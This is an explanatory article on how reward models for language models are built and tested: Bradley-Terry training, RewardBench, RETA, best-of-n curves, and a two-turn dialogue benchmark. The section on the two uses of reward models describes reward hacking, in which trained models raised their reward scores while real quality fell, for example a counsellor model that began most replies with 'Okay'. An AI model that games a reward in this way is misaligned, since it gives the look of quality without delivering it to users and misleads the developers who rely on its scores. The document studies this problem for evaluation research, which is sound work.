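# How reliable reward models are on multi-turn dialogue, and why this is hard to measure

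## What a reward model does and how its judgement is tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's replies as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use the scores to train the system and to choose among its replies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. All ten beat chance at picking helpful single replies, but on two-turn conversations several did no better than chance and some did worse.

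People usually send more than one message, so the result matters if it holds up. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how developers build reward models and what "chance" means in such a test.

### From preferences to a number

The most common kind is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number for each input. Developers usually start from a copy of a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then need examples of human preference, so a labeller reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the best-known public test of reward models, describes the resulting data as trios, each made up of a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one.

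Nobody in this process says what number a reply deserves. The link between choices and numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives two replies the scores r1 and r2, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers come close to 100%. Suppose the model gives one reply 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted probability that a labeller will pick the first reply is about 82%. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P across all the pairs. In the example, −log P is 0.20 if the labeller picked the first reply and 1.70 if the labeller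 picked the second. In the second case, training lowers the first reply's score and raises the second's.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with another reward model's 2.0. Both replies in a training pair also answer the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. For this reason, a sensible test compares replies to the same prompt.

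The formula also works when the prompt is an entire conversation so far and the reply is its next turn. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a scalar reward model on pairs of whole conversations, so r1 and r2 are scores for complete conversations.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade replies in words, whereas a scalar reward model gives a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats "generative reward model" as another name for an LLM judge. *RankJudge* (2026), a system for generating tests of LLM judges on conversations, notes that judge frameworks typically work either pointwise, grading one reply at a time, or pairwise, comparing two.

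The prompt format affects the result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2024 test, tried two prompts on each judge. One showed it four replies and asked for the best, and the other asked it to rate each reply separately from 1 to 10. With ratings, the judges tended to give several replies the same grade, so the testers had to award partial credit for ties. Scalar reward models rarely have this problem, because their scores are fine-grained.

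In those 2025 results, a small reward model also outscored some large general models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, against 79.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both companies have released much stronger models since.

### Two uses, and the harm a bad score does in each

The first use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of the last step. The language model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and the reward model scores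 each one. An update then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This process repeats for hundreds of steps.

The second use, best-of-n, does not train the language model. The system generates n replies, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This requires the computation for n replies instead of one.

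Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the reply. When the score rises but quality stays flat or falls, this is called reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. The reward score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60% of its replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. Another model, which they trained to write stories, ended up using the word "galactic" in nearly every one.

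The counselling reward model matched the labels on 78% of the pairs in its own test set, so it was not obviously poor. When the counsellor model was trained on longer exchanges, writing up to four replies to a simulated patient, its benchmark score again rose at first and then declined while the reward kept rising.

For mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes a test. Baldo and colleagues argue that reward models still have a role in open-ended work where no such check exists, which includes much of ordinary conversation.

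In best-of-n the harm is more immediate. A reward model that ranks replies at random returns a random reply, which wastes computation but leaves the user no worse off on average. One that ranks them systematically wrongly returns a reply worse than the system's usual output, and a larger n makes this worse because there are more bad replies to choose from. As a control, Malik and colleagues made some reward models like this by flipping the preferences in the training data. With the worst of them choosing among 16 replies, the average score over a set of standard tasks was 20.8. With nine ordinary reward models choosing from replies by the same language model, the average scores were between 48.0 and 53.8. When the same bad reward model was used in RLHF, a language model's score on a different set of tasks fell from 54.1 to 38.0. The below-chance scores are therefore the more worrying part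 of the two-turn finding, because a developer would do better to use no reward model than one that ranks replies systematically wrongly.

### What a test consists of

Testing a reward model requires replies for it to score. These are written by a language model called the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for the model that acts, as opposed to the one that scores). Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text by the language model they were built from, ranking it higher than other reward models do. A test with a single reference policy can therefore give some reward models an advantage over others.

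Testing a reward model also requires an oracle, a source of quality scores that the tester treats as correct. The oracle can be people or a stronger model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4. An oracle can be wrong, and people often disagree with each other. Lambert and colleagues report that this disagreement limits accuracy to 60 to 70% on some older sets of human preferences, so a reward model that scores 65% on such a set may be about as good as the labels allow.

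The simplest summary of a test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred item higher. Any score should be compared with the random baseline, which is the score that choosing at random would earn. The baseline is 50% for pairs and 25% for *RewardBench 2*, where the model must pick the one correct reply out of four. For RETA, the measure that Chen and colleagues introduced, it is 1.0.

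A trained model can score below the baseline on single replies too. *RewardBench* includes a set of 134 pairs, each with a correct reply and a reply to a closely related but different instruction. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model that got 91% on a more ordinary set of pairs, got 31.3% on this one. Guessing on 134 pairs would score between about 41% and 59% nineteen times out of twenty, so the model was not guessing. Its scores must have followed some feature that was more common in the wrong replies. Results at the baseline and results well below it need different explanations, and a report that calls both "failed" obscures this difference.

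### What changes in a conversation

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The history of a reply is all the earlier turns plus the user message the reply answers.

For example, a user planning a dinner for six mentions in the first turn that one guest has a severe nut allergy and asks for a starter. The assistant suggests tomato soup. In the second turn, the user asks for a main course, and the assistant suggests roast squash with rice. In the third, the user asks for a dessert that will keep overnight, and the assistant gives a clear recipe for almond cake, with quantities for six and a note on storage.

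Judged only by the last message, that reply is very good, and many labellers would pick it over a two-line recipe for lemon sorbet. But given the earlier messages, it could put a guest in hospital. The fault can also be in an earlier reply. If the assistant had suggested almonds in the squash and sorbet for dessert, its last reply would be fine but the conversation would still be bad.

Li and colleagues say an evaluator of conversations must judge the quality of each reply and also qualities such as coherence, consistency and effective use of the history. It should also judge repetition, because a single reply that opens with "Okay" is fine but a counsellor who opens every reply that way is irritating. Dropped instructions, like the one about nuts, have their own benchmarks. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether language models keep to a user's changing constraints over conversations of 50 turns.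 According to *RankJudge*, earlier work consistently finds that skill on single turns does not carry over to success across several.

Those results concern the models that write replies. The models that score the replies may or may not have the same weakness. A scalar reward model can take the whole history as input, so its design allows it to mark down the almond cake, but a test on isolated questions gives no evidence about whether it would.

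### RewardBench

For most of the time that developers have publicly compared reward models, they have used isolated questions. Malik and colleagues call *RewardBench* the first and most widely used benchmark for reward models. It holds nearly 3,000 pairs in four sections: ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. People checked the data, and a public leaderboard shows the results.

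A high place on such a leaderboard predicts how well a reward model will do in best-of-16 more reliably than how well it will work in training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average score on *RewardBench 2* and performance in best-of-16. They also tried 17 reward models in RLHF. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, gave the best results in best-of-16, but training against it raised a language model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Several reward models with benchmark scores in the fifties and sixties raised the same language model's score to about 60. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to the top scorer having been built from a different language model than the one being trained.

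The leaderboard barely tests multi-turn conversations. Every pair in the four main sections is single-turn. The only multi-turn data comes from an older Anthropic preference set, one of four sets in a fifth section that counts half as much as each main section. Conversations therefore make up at most one thirty-sixth of the final score, less than 3%, so a reward model could judge them very badly and still rank near the top. *RewardBench 2* replaced the sections with six new ones (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers), but none of them is about behaviour over several turns.

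Some of Lambert and colleagues' chat pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. They kept only the first part of each question, mainly because including the second would make the two items in a pair differ throughout the conversation and not only in the last reply, and reward models do not normally get such input. Chen and colleagues chose their public reward models from among the leaders on *RewardBench*, but used both parts of the MT-Bench questions for their conversation test.

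## Choosing a score and its random baseline

Chen and colleagues report their two-turn finding in RETA, a score few other testers use. A reader who knows only pairwise accuracy can't tell whether a RETA of 1.03 is good or bad. Different scores also rank the same reward models differently, so the choice of score partly determines the result.

One small example can illustrate all of these scores. A language model writes eight replies to one prompt, and the oracle scores them 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, for an average of 6.5. A reward model then ranks the replies, and their oracle scores, from the top of its ranking to the bottom, are 7, 9, 8, 6, 7, 5, 6 and 4. The ranking is decent, but it puts a reply that scored 7 first, above the 9 and the 8.

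### Counting correct choices

Eight replies make 28 pairs. The reward model ranks the better reply higher in 22 of them and lower in 4. In the other 2, the oracle gives both replies the same score, so neither order is right. If the tester leaves out these ties, pairwise accuracy is 22 out of 26, or 85%, and the random baseline is 50%. If the tester counts them as errors, accuracy is 79% and the baseline falls to 46%, because a random ranking can't get the tied pairs right either.

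The second rule is easy to adopt without noticing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines accuracy as the share of pairs for which the difference between the reward model's scores has the same sign as the difference between the true scores. When the true scores are tied, their difference has sign zero, so the pair counts as correct only if the reward model also gives both replies exactly the same score, which a scalar reward model rarely does. If a fifth of the pairs were tied, random guessing would score 40%, and a tester who compared a result of 45% with the usual 50% would wrongly report that the model was worse than chance.

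*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six sections, each prompt comes with one good reply and three bad ones, and the reward model gets the point only if it scores the good reply highest. Malik and colleagues chose four replies over two partly to lower the random baseline, which leaves more room between guessing and a good score. If an LLM judge's ratings tie, it gets half a point when the good reply shares the top rating with one other reply, a third when it shares with two and a quarter when it shares with all three, so a judge that rates every reply the same scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the section scores, although the sections range from 102 to 495 prompts.

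The 25% baseline doesn't apply to the sixth section, whose questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. Part of the score depends on whether the reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. With seven correct answers and three incorrect ones, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of putting all the correct ones first.

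Accuracy on pairs can't be compared directly with accuracy on sets of four replies. If a reward model's errors follow a normal distribution and it gets 80% of pairs right, it would pick the good reply out of four about 61% of the time, because that reply has to score higher than three others. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on *RewardBench*. They attribute this to harder data, but the change of format would account for a good part of the drop.

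Some benchmarks report both pairwise and multiple-choice accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how reward models handle differing preferences, calls its multiple-choice score "best-of-N accuracy". Like the score in *RewardBench 2*, it is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the preferred reply above all the alternatives. It doesn't measure the quality of the replies that a best-of-n system returns.

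These scores also don't account for the size of a mistake. Ranking a response rated 8 above one rated 9 lowers the score as much as ranking a 4 above a 9, even though only the second mistake would be obvious to a user.

### Best-of-n curves

A best-of-n curve takes the size of mistakes into account. For each n, it shows the average oracle score of the reply the reward model ranks highest among n generated replies. To avoid labeling new replies for every n, testers label one large pool per prompt and average the top choice's score over every possible set of n replies from that pool.

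In the example, the expected score at n = 1 is 6.5, the average across all eight replies. It rises to 7.29 with two replies and 7.66 with four, then drops to 7.0 with all eight, because the reward model now always picks its top-ranked reply, which is flawed. The random baseline is a flat line at the n = 1 score, and a reward model that scores below it picks worse replies on average than random choice would.

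The pool of eight shows in miniature what happens in large ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the curve as a weighted average. Let u be a reply's position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of replies at that position. Then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is equal for all replies when n = 1 and concentrates on the highest-scored replies as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it is on the top 1% of replies. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve can turn down only if Q does, meaning that in some part of the ranking, higher-scored replies are worse on average.

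A reward model can be right on average and still have this fault. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple condition for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores for each kind follow a normal distribution. The curve rises and later falls if right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, because in a large enough batch some wrong answer will get a freakishly high score. The turning point is roughly

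n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ),

where μ is the average and σ the spread, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Suppose right answers average 1 with a spread of 1, and wrong answers average 0. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.4, trouble starts at around 23 replies. If it is 1.3, it starts at around 260, and a tester who stopped at 64 would never see it.

Chen and colleagues criticize these curves because each point depends on a single reply per batch. They drew a second set of curves for the reply that each reward model ranked second, and it looked very different from the first. In the example, the top-ranked reply scores 7 and the second-ranked reply scores 9.

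They also measured this with mean reciprocal rank. A reward model scores 1 on a prompt if the oracle ranks its chosen reply first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Choosing at random from 256 replies would average about 0.024. Chen and colleagues' five-headed reward model, which averages five outputs, came ninth of ten when they scored its first choice and second when they scored its second choice. An ensemble of three of their other models dropped from second to sixth. Only Starling-7B, in first, and Deberta-0.3B, in seventh, kept their places.

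Luck on a few prompts can produce such jumps. There were 100 prompts, so picking the oracle's favourite on one more of them adds 0.01 to the average. The gap between second and ninth place was 0.07, or about seven prompts. More prompts would make the measure more stable. A developer who plans to use best-of-n will show users the first choice, so its quality is what matters, even if the estimate is noisy.

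### RETA step by step

Chen and colleagues' answer to the noise is to average over a whole slice of the ranking. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, the reference policy writes N replies and the oracle scores all of them.
2. The reward model ranks the replies.
3. The tester takes the top fraction η of the ranking, usually a quarter, and averages the oracle's scores for those replies.
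4. The tester divides this by the average oracle score of all the replies to that prompt.
5. The tester averages the resulting ratios over all prompts.

In the example, the top quarter of the eight is two. The top two in the ranking scored 7 and 9, which average 8, so RETA is 8 / 6.5 = 1.23. A worse reward model whose top two scored 5 and 6 would get 5.5 / 6.5 = 0.85. A model that ranked at random would get 6.5 / 6.5 = 1 on average, which is the baseline. The oracle's top two, 9 and 8, give the ceiling of 1.31.

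Chen and colleagues call the division in step 4 the normaliser. Without it, a set of easy prompts would raise every score. They checked its effect using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the replies were to the language model that wrote them. As perplexity rose, the normalised scores stayed nearly flat, while the scores without the normaliser fell and so would have depended on the choice of prompts.

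Best-of-n depends on n, however many replies the tester collects. Chen and colleagues prove that RETA converges to a fixed value as the pool of replies grows. This value is the expected oracle score of a reply that the reward model puts in the top η, divided by the expected oracle score of any reply. For a single prompt, it is closely related to the "tail excess" of Gui and colleagues, which subtracts the overall average instead of dividing by it. The two measures always agree on whether a reward model is better or worse than chance on that prompt.

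RETA at η = 1/4 averages over the top quarter of the ranking, where the average position of a reply is 0.875. The winner in best-of-7 has the same average position, so this score is informative about modest selection but not very informative about best-of-64, where half of the weight is on the top 1%. Testing for large n requires a smaller η, which makes the estimate noisier. Chen and colleagues therefore plot RETA against η. On their helpfulness test, the scores of three of the ten models fell as η approached zero. One of the three was Deberta-0.3B, a very small model that beat all the others when η was above about a third.

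### Estimating it from a finite pool

Chen and colleagues worry about two sources of error that arise because a real pool of replies is finite. If the tester computes RETA on small samples of replies, the cut-off for "top quarter" will often be wrong. If the tester uses the entire pool once, the result will reflect the quirks of that single sample.

They compromise by drawing random samples of n replies from the N labelled ones, with n between 3N^(2/3) and 5N^(2/3), and averaging the results. For N = 256, n runs from about 121 to 202. They draw 200 samples to estimate the average at each n, and interpolate when a quarter of n is not a whole number. The exponent 2/3 comes from statistical theory about a simpler problem, estimating how much a quantile varies under resampling. They chose the 3 and the 5 by experiment.

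Resampling smooths the RETA estimate but adds no information, because all the samples come from the same 256 replies to the same prompts. If the prompts are few or unusual, the smoothed estimate will still be unrepresentative.

### Share of the possible gain

Another weakness of RETA is that it depends on where the oracle's scale starts. If the oracle in the example had marked from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every reply would have scored one point lower. The ranking and the differences between scores would be the same, but RETA would rise from 1.23 to 7 / 5.5 = 1.27.

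Reporting the share of the possible gain that a model achieves avoids this. Random selection scores 0% and the oracle scores 100%. The average reply in the example scores 6.5 and the oracle's top pair averages 8.5, so perfect selection gains 2 points. The reward model gains 1.5 of them, or 75%, on either scale. The worse model's top pair, 5 and 6, averages 1 point below the average reply, so that model scores −50%.

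*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent. It compares language models optimised with different reward models using a "normalised drop ratio", which is the improvement the reward model delivers divided by the improvement the oracle would deliver. A published RETA can be converted to this kind of ratio by subtracting 1 and dividing by the oracle's RETA minus 1. The conversion is approximate when the scores are averages over many prompts. It also slightly understates the reward model's performance, because the oracle's top replies include some that it overrated by chance, and no reward model could be expected to reproduce those chance errors.

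### The helpfulness benchmark

Chen and colleagues built their main test from the test split of Anthropic's Helpful data, a set of conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. They used the text before the final reply as the prompt, so some prompts contain earlier turns, but the reward model only has to rank final replies. They picked 100 of these prompts with a sampling method that favours variety.

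The reference policy, Llama-2-7B-Chat, wrote 256 replies to each prompt. The oracle, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, was given a reference answer with each reply and graded the reply from 1 to 10 for correctness and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues averaged ten grades per reply. Labelling all 25,600 replies cost $199.30, and testing another reward model on them requires no new labels.

They tested ten reward models, none with more than 7 billion parameters per network. Five were public. They built the other five from Llama-2-7B and trained them on about 43,000 pairs from the same Anthropic data. These were three models with different training settings (RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3), the five-headed model (RM5H), and the ensemble (RMEns).

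The table below gives their RETA scores at η = 1/4 alongside two kinds of pairwise accuracy. The first uses the original test pairs, labeled by people's choices. The second uses all pairs of generated replies, labeled by GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The last column gives RETA as a share of the possible gain.

| Reward model | Accuracy, human-labelled pairs | Accuracy, generated pairs | RETA | Share of possible gain |
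|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.4% | 1.063 | 34% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 1.061 | 33% |
| RMv1-7B | 75.0% | 73.3% | 1.057 | 31% |
| RM5H-7B | 74.3% | 76.2% | 1.056 | 31% |
| RMEns-3x7B | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.056 | 30% |
| RMv3-7B | 71.5% | 73.8% | 1.055 | 30% |
| RMv2-7B | 74.7% | 71.6% | 1.054 | 29% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1.039 | 21% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 42.8% | 1.036 | 20% |
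| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 42.5% | 1.032 | 18% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 1.184 | 100% |

All ten reward models beat 1.0 by small margins. Even the oracle, which selects perfectly, reaches only 1.184, because one language model's 256 replies to the same prompt don't differ much in quality. The best reward models achieve about a third of the gain from perfect selection, and the worst achieve a little under a fifth.

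The five models that Chen and colleagues trained all score between 1.054 and 1.057 on a test of only 100 prompts, so their order means very little. The gap between this group and the bottom three is much larger, about 0.015 at its narrowest.

The table is too old to guide the choice of a reward model. None of its ten models appears among the leaders that Malik and colleagues listed for *RewardBench 2* in 2025, and better ones have come out since. The table is still useful as a reference point for the two-turn benchmark, on which Chen and colleagues tested the same ten.

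Another measurement supports RETA. GPT-4 compared its own answers with the 64 replies each reward model ranked highest for each prompt. Starling-7B's selections won 32.9% of the time and Pythia-1.4B's 27.1%, and the order of the ten models was close to their order by RETA. But GPT-4 judged both tests, so the agreement is little evidence that people would rank the models the same way. The win rates also have no random baseline, so they aren't enough to tell whether 27.1% is better than an average reply would do.

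### RAFT-3B

RAFT-3B, a public model trained specifically for the Anthropic data, got 83.3% of the human-labelled pairs right, while the next best model got 75.0%. But RAFT-3B ranked ninth of ten by RETA. Chen and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on the test pairs. If so, the 83.3% reflects memorization. Testing on freshly generated replies avoids this problem because nobody could have trained on them.

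The other gap is harder to explain. RAFT-3B scored 42.8% on pairs of generated replies, apparently worse than guessing. Yet its RETA, computed from the same replies and oracle scores, is above 1. By a separate measure, it also picked out good replies better than chance. Its own top 64 included 36.5% of the 64 replies per prompt that the oracle rated highest, where guessing would find 25%. Pythia-1.4B shows the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues do not explain it.

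Tied oracle scores are one possibility, because the real baseline would be below 50% if the pairwise calculation counted ties as errors, as in the example. The published figures suggest that ties were common, at least near the top. The oracle's second choice has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.725. An outright second place would score 0.5 and a tie for first place would score 1.0, so the two best replies must have had the same score on about 45 of the 100 prompts.

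Ties in the oracle's scores can't fully explain RAFT-3B's 42.8%, because the same tied pairs would count against every reward model. Ziya-7B had 36.3% of the oracle's favourites in its top 64, almost the same as RAFT-3B, yet it scored 72.0% on the generated pairs. Ties in a reward model's own scores, for example from rounding, could have affected the two models differently, but this is a guess. Until someone recomputes the 42.8%, it is weak evidence that RAFT-3B ranks replies backwards.

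Chen and colleagues instead conclude from the generated pairs that this kind of accuracy is untrustworthy, because Ziya-7B does fairly well on it and poorly on most other measures. They suggest the reason is that this accuracy covers the entire ranking, including replies that no system would ever select.

### How much weight the top deserves

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for that argument. It analyses what happens when a developer optimises a language model against a reward model that misorders replies in part of the quality range. Errors among the best replies do by far the most damage. In the paper's calculations, if the reward model correctly orders only the top 10% of replies and misgrades the rest, results soon approach the best achievable as optimisation increases. If it reverses the order at the top, results look acceptable under light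 optimisation and then collapse. The analysis assumes that the reward model's score depends only on a reply's true quality, whereas real reward models also react to length, style and many other features.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the ground truth for the others. They then checked which test scores best predicted the outcome of best-of-n sampling. Accuracy on pairs from the middle and lower part of the quality range predicted it better than accuracy on pairs from the top. With five replies per prompt, most of the scores they tried did about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.64 for accuracy with two replies per prompt. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the estimates. For a fixed number of labelled replies, collecting more replies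 per prompt generally helped more than collecting more prompts, although the benefit shrank as the test grew.

Gui and colleagues compared a top-slice score with ordinary ranking accuracy on public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 replies per prompt. They used each score to predict where limiting n would improve the results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the top-slice score reached 0.983 and ranking accuracy 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the top-slice score can't replace ranking accuracy. Its advantage is that it shows the n at which results start to get worse.

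In the same data, results depended heavily on the task. For six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the eighth of replies that the reward model scored highest was worse than the average reply. All six were in code generation. One involved Starling-7B, apparently the model that ranked first for Chen and colleagues. Choosing programs with it lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points. A reward model can thus be well above the baseline for helpful chat and well below it for code, even when the score and method stay the same.

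The choice of formula matters less to a tester than having several scored replies per prompt and the right baseline for each score. Once an oracle has graded every reply, the tester can compute pairwise accuracy, a best-of-n curve and RETA from the same labels. When these measures conflict as sharply as they do for RAFT-3B, the tester should check the calculation for errors before attributing the conflict to the reward model.

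## Comparing single replies with two-turn conversations

Chen and colleagues also tested the same ten reward models on a second test, made up of two-turn conversations. Several did no better than chance and some did worse. But the extra turn is only one of several differences between the tests, and the second is also much smaller.

### MT-Bench

The conversations start from MT-Bench, a chatbot test that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 question sets by hand, each with a first user message and a follow-up. Each of eight categories has ten sets: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences.

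In one set, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. In another, the user gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for an x that makes f(x) zero. Since f(2) is zero, a correct first answer also answers the second question, and an arithmetic error in the first turn can make both answers wrong.

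In MT-Bench, the follow-up is the same whatever the assistant wrote first. The benchmark can show whether the assistant builds on its own earlier text, but not how it deals with a user who complains about its first reply or corrects it.

LLM judges had trouble with this dependence on the first reply. When Zheng and colleagues first split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes confused which assistant had written which reply. In one case, the user asked two assistants for ideas and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". One assistant correctly developed the second idea from its own list, but GPT-4 checked the plan against the other assistant's list and marked it down as off-topic. Putting both full conversations into a single prompt largely solved the problem.

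### The experiment and its results

Chen and colleagues chose 20 of the 80 question sets, using the same method to get variety as in the helpfulness test. Llama-2-7B-Chat, again the reference policy, wrote 256 two-turn conversations for each set. GPT-4 Turbo, again the oracle, read each conversation alongside a reference conversation and gave the whole conversation a single grade from 1 to 10. Labelling all 5,120 conversations cost $64.

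The single grade covers both replies. Zheng and colleagues graded each turn separately and, for the second turn, instructed the judge to focus on the second answer. Chen and colleagues softened this to "moderately emphasize". They attribute the change to limitations in how reward models evaluate multi-turn conversations, but don't explain those limitations. Nobody knows how much weight GPT-4 gave each reply under the softened prompt.

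The scores are RETA scores, which compare the oracle's grades for the conversations a reward model rates highest with the average grade. Chen and colleagues plot the scores as curves and describe the results in words but give no table of values, so figures for individual models can only be read off the graphs. They say they released their code and benchmark, but the paper links to neither.

Starling-7B came first, as it had on helpfulness. Ziya-7B came second, although it had ranked eighth of ten on helpfulness. According to the written results, the ensemble of three reward models and the five-headed model brought no improvement. The text does not include the number or names of the models at or below the random baseline.

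The ensemble's failure is not very surprising. Averaging helps when the members make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of three reward models cuts the variance of the error by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. All three members started from the same language model and learned from the same pairs, so they probably share most of their mistakes. The five heads have even more in common, because they sit on one network. The ensemble hadn't beaten its best member on helpfulness either.

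Five of the ten reward models are therefore closely related. If one of them performs poorly on MT-Bench, the other four are likely to as well, so several failures among them may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single failure.

A reward model could also have a RETA below 1.0 despite ordering most pairs of the 256 conversations correctly, if it ranked a few bad conversations at the top. The curves cover many values of η, and it is unclear from the written results whether the worse-than-random scores occur at the small values, where the estimates are noisiest.

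### What changed besides the number of turns

The reference policy, the oracle model and the number of samples per prompt stayed the same. Much else did not.

| | Helpfulness test | Two-turn test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 20 |
| Source | Anthropic's Helpful data | MT-Bench |
| Subjects | Open-ended requests for help, advice or a task | Eight categories, including mathematics, coding and reasoning |
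| Dialogue before the scored text | Often | Never |
| Replies that vary between samples | One | Two |
| Oracle's task | Grade the reply | Grade the conversation, with moderate emphasis on the second reply |

Ziya-7B's jump from eighth place to second is the best clue that the subjects mattered. Chen and colleagues included it because it did well on the MT-Bench questions in *RewardBench*, which uses only the first question of each set. So Ziya-7B was already good at judging single-turn answers to this kind of question.

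The change of subject probably had the opposite effect on most of the other models. Six of the ten, RAFT-3B and the five that Chen and colleagues trained, had learned from the same Anthropic data that supplied the helpfulness prompts, so the helpfulness test was more familiar to them than the two-turn test. Grading the first replies to the MT-Bench questions alone would have helped to separate the effect of the subject from that of the second turn, and Llama-2-7B-Chat had already written those replies.

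#### The "single-turn" prompts often contain a conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the Helpful data. A worker asked a language model for help with something. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

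Only the first of the four has no earlier dialogue. If the 100 prompts Chen and colleagues picked are typical, about 75 of them contain at least one earlier exchange, and some contain three, which is more than any conversation in the two-turn test. So the reward models had to read dialogue in both tests. The tests differ in how many replies varied, which was one in the helpfulness test and two in the two-turn test.

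Bai and colleagues also checked whether earlier dialogue made their own reward models less accurate. The models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, and after that their accuracy hardly changed. This comparison is fairer than the one between the helpfulness test and MT-Bench because the same kind of worker supplied the prompts and labels at every turn, although people ask different things late in a conversation than at the start. The result is evidence that earlier turns alone don't make a reward model unreliable, at least when it has trained on similar conversations.

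#### Why two varying replies are harder to rank than one

A reward model might ignore the first reply and judge only the second. A simple calculation shows how much that would cost. Suppose the quality of each reply follows a normal distribution with the same spread, the two are independent, and the oracle's grade is a weighted average with weight w on the second reply. A reward model that ignores the first reply then keeps this share of its advantage over chance:

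w / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

If "moderately emphasize" meant a weight of 0.6, the share would be 83%. Pythia-1.4B, the weakest model on helpfulness, had a RETA of 1.032 there. Losing 17% of its advantage would lower that to about 1.027, still above the baseline. Ignoring the first reply is therefore not enough to explain the result.

A less obvious problem comes from how reward models are trained. A model's score can be treated as s + c, where s reflects the final reply and c depends only on the history. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two replies with the same history, so c cancels and training never determines its value. This doesn't affect the ranking in the helpfulness test, where all 256 replies to a prompt share one history. In the two-turn test, each second reply follows a different first reply, so c varies between conversations and affects their ranking.

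If c varies at random and k is its spread relative to the spread of s, the reward model keeps 1/√(1 + k²) of its remaining advantage. With k = 3 that is 32%, and a RETA of 1.027 drops to about 1.008, which is too small to distinguish from guessing on 20 prompts. The value of k is unknown for real reward models. Also, c need not be random, because a good reward model might well give higher scores to conversations with good first replies, although its training does not ensure this.

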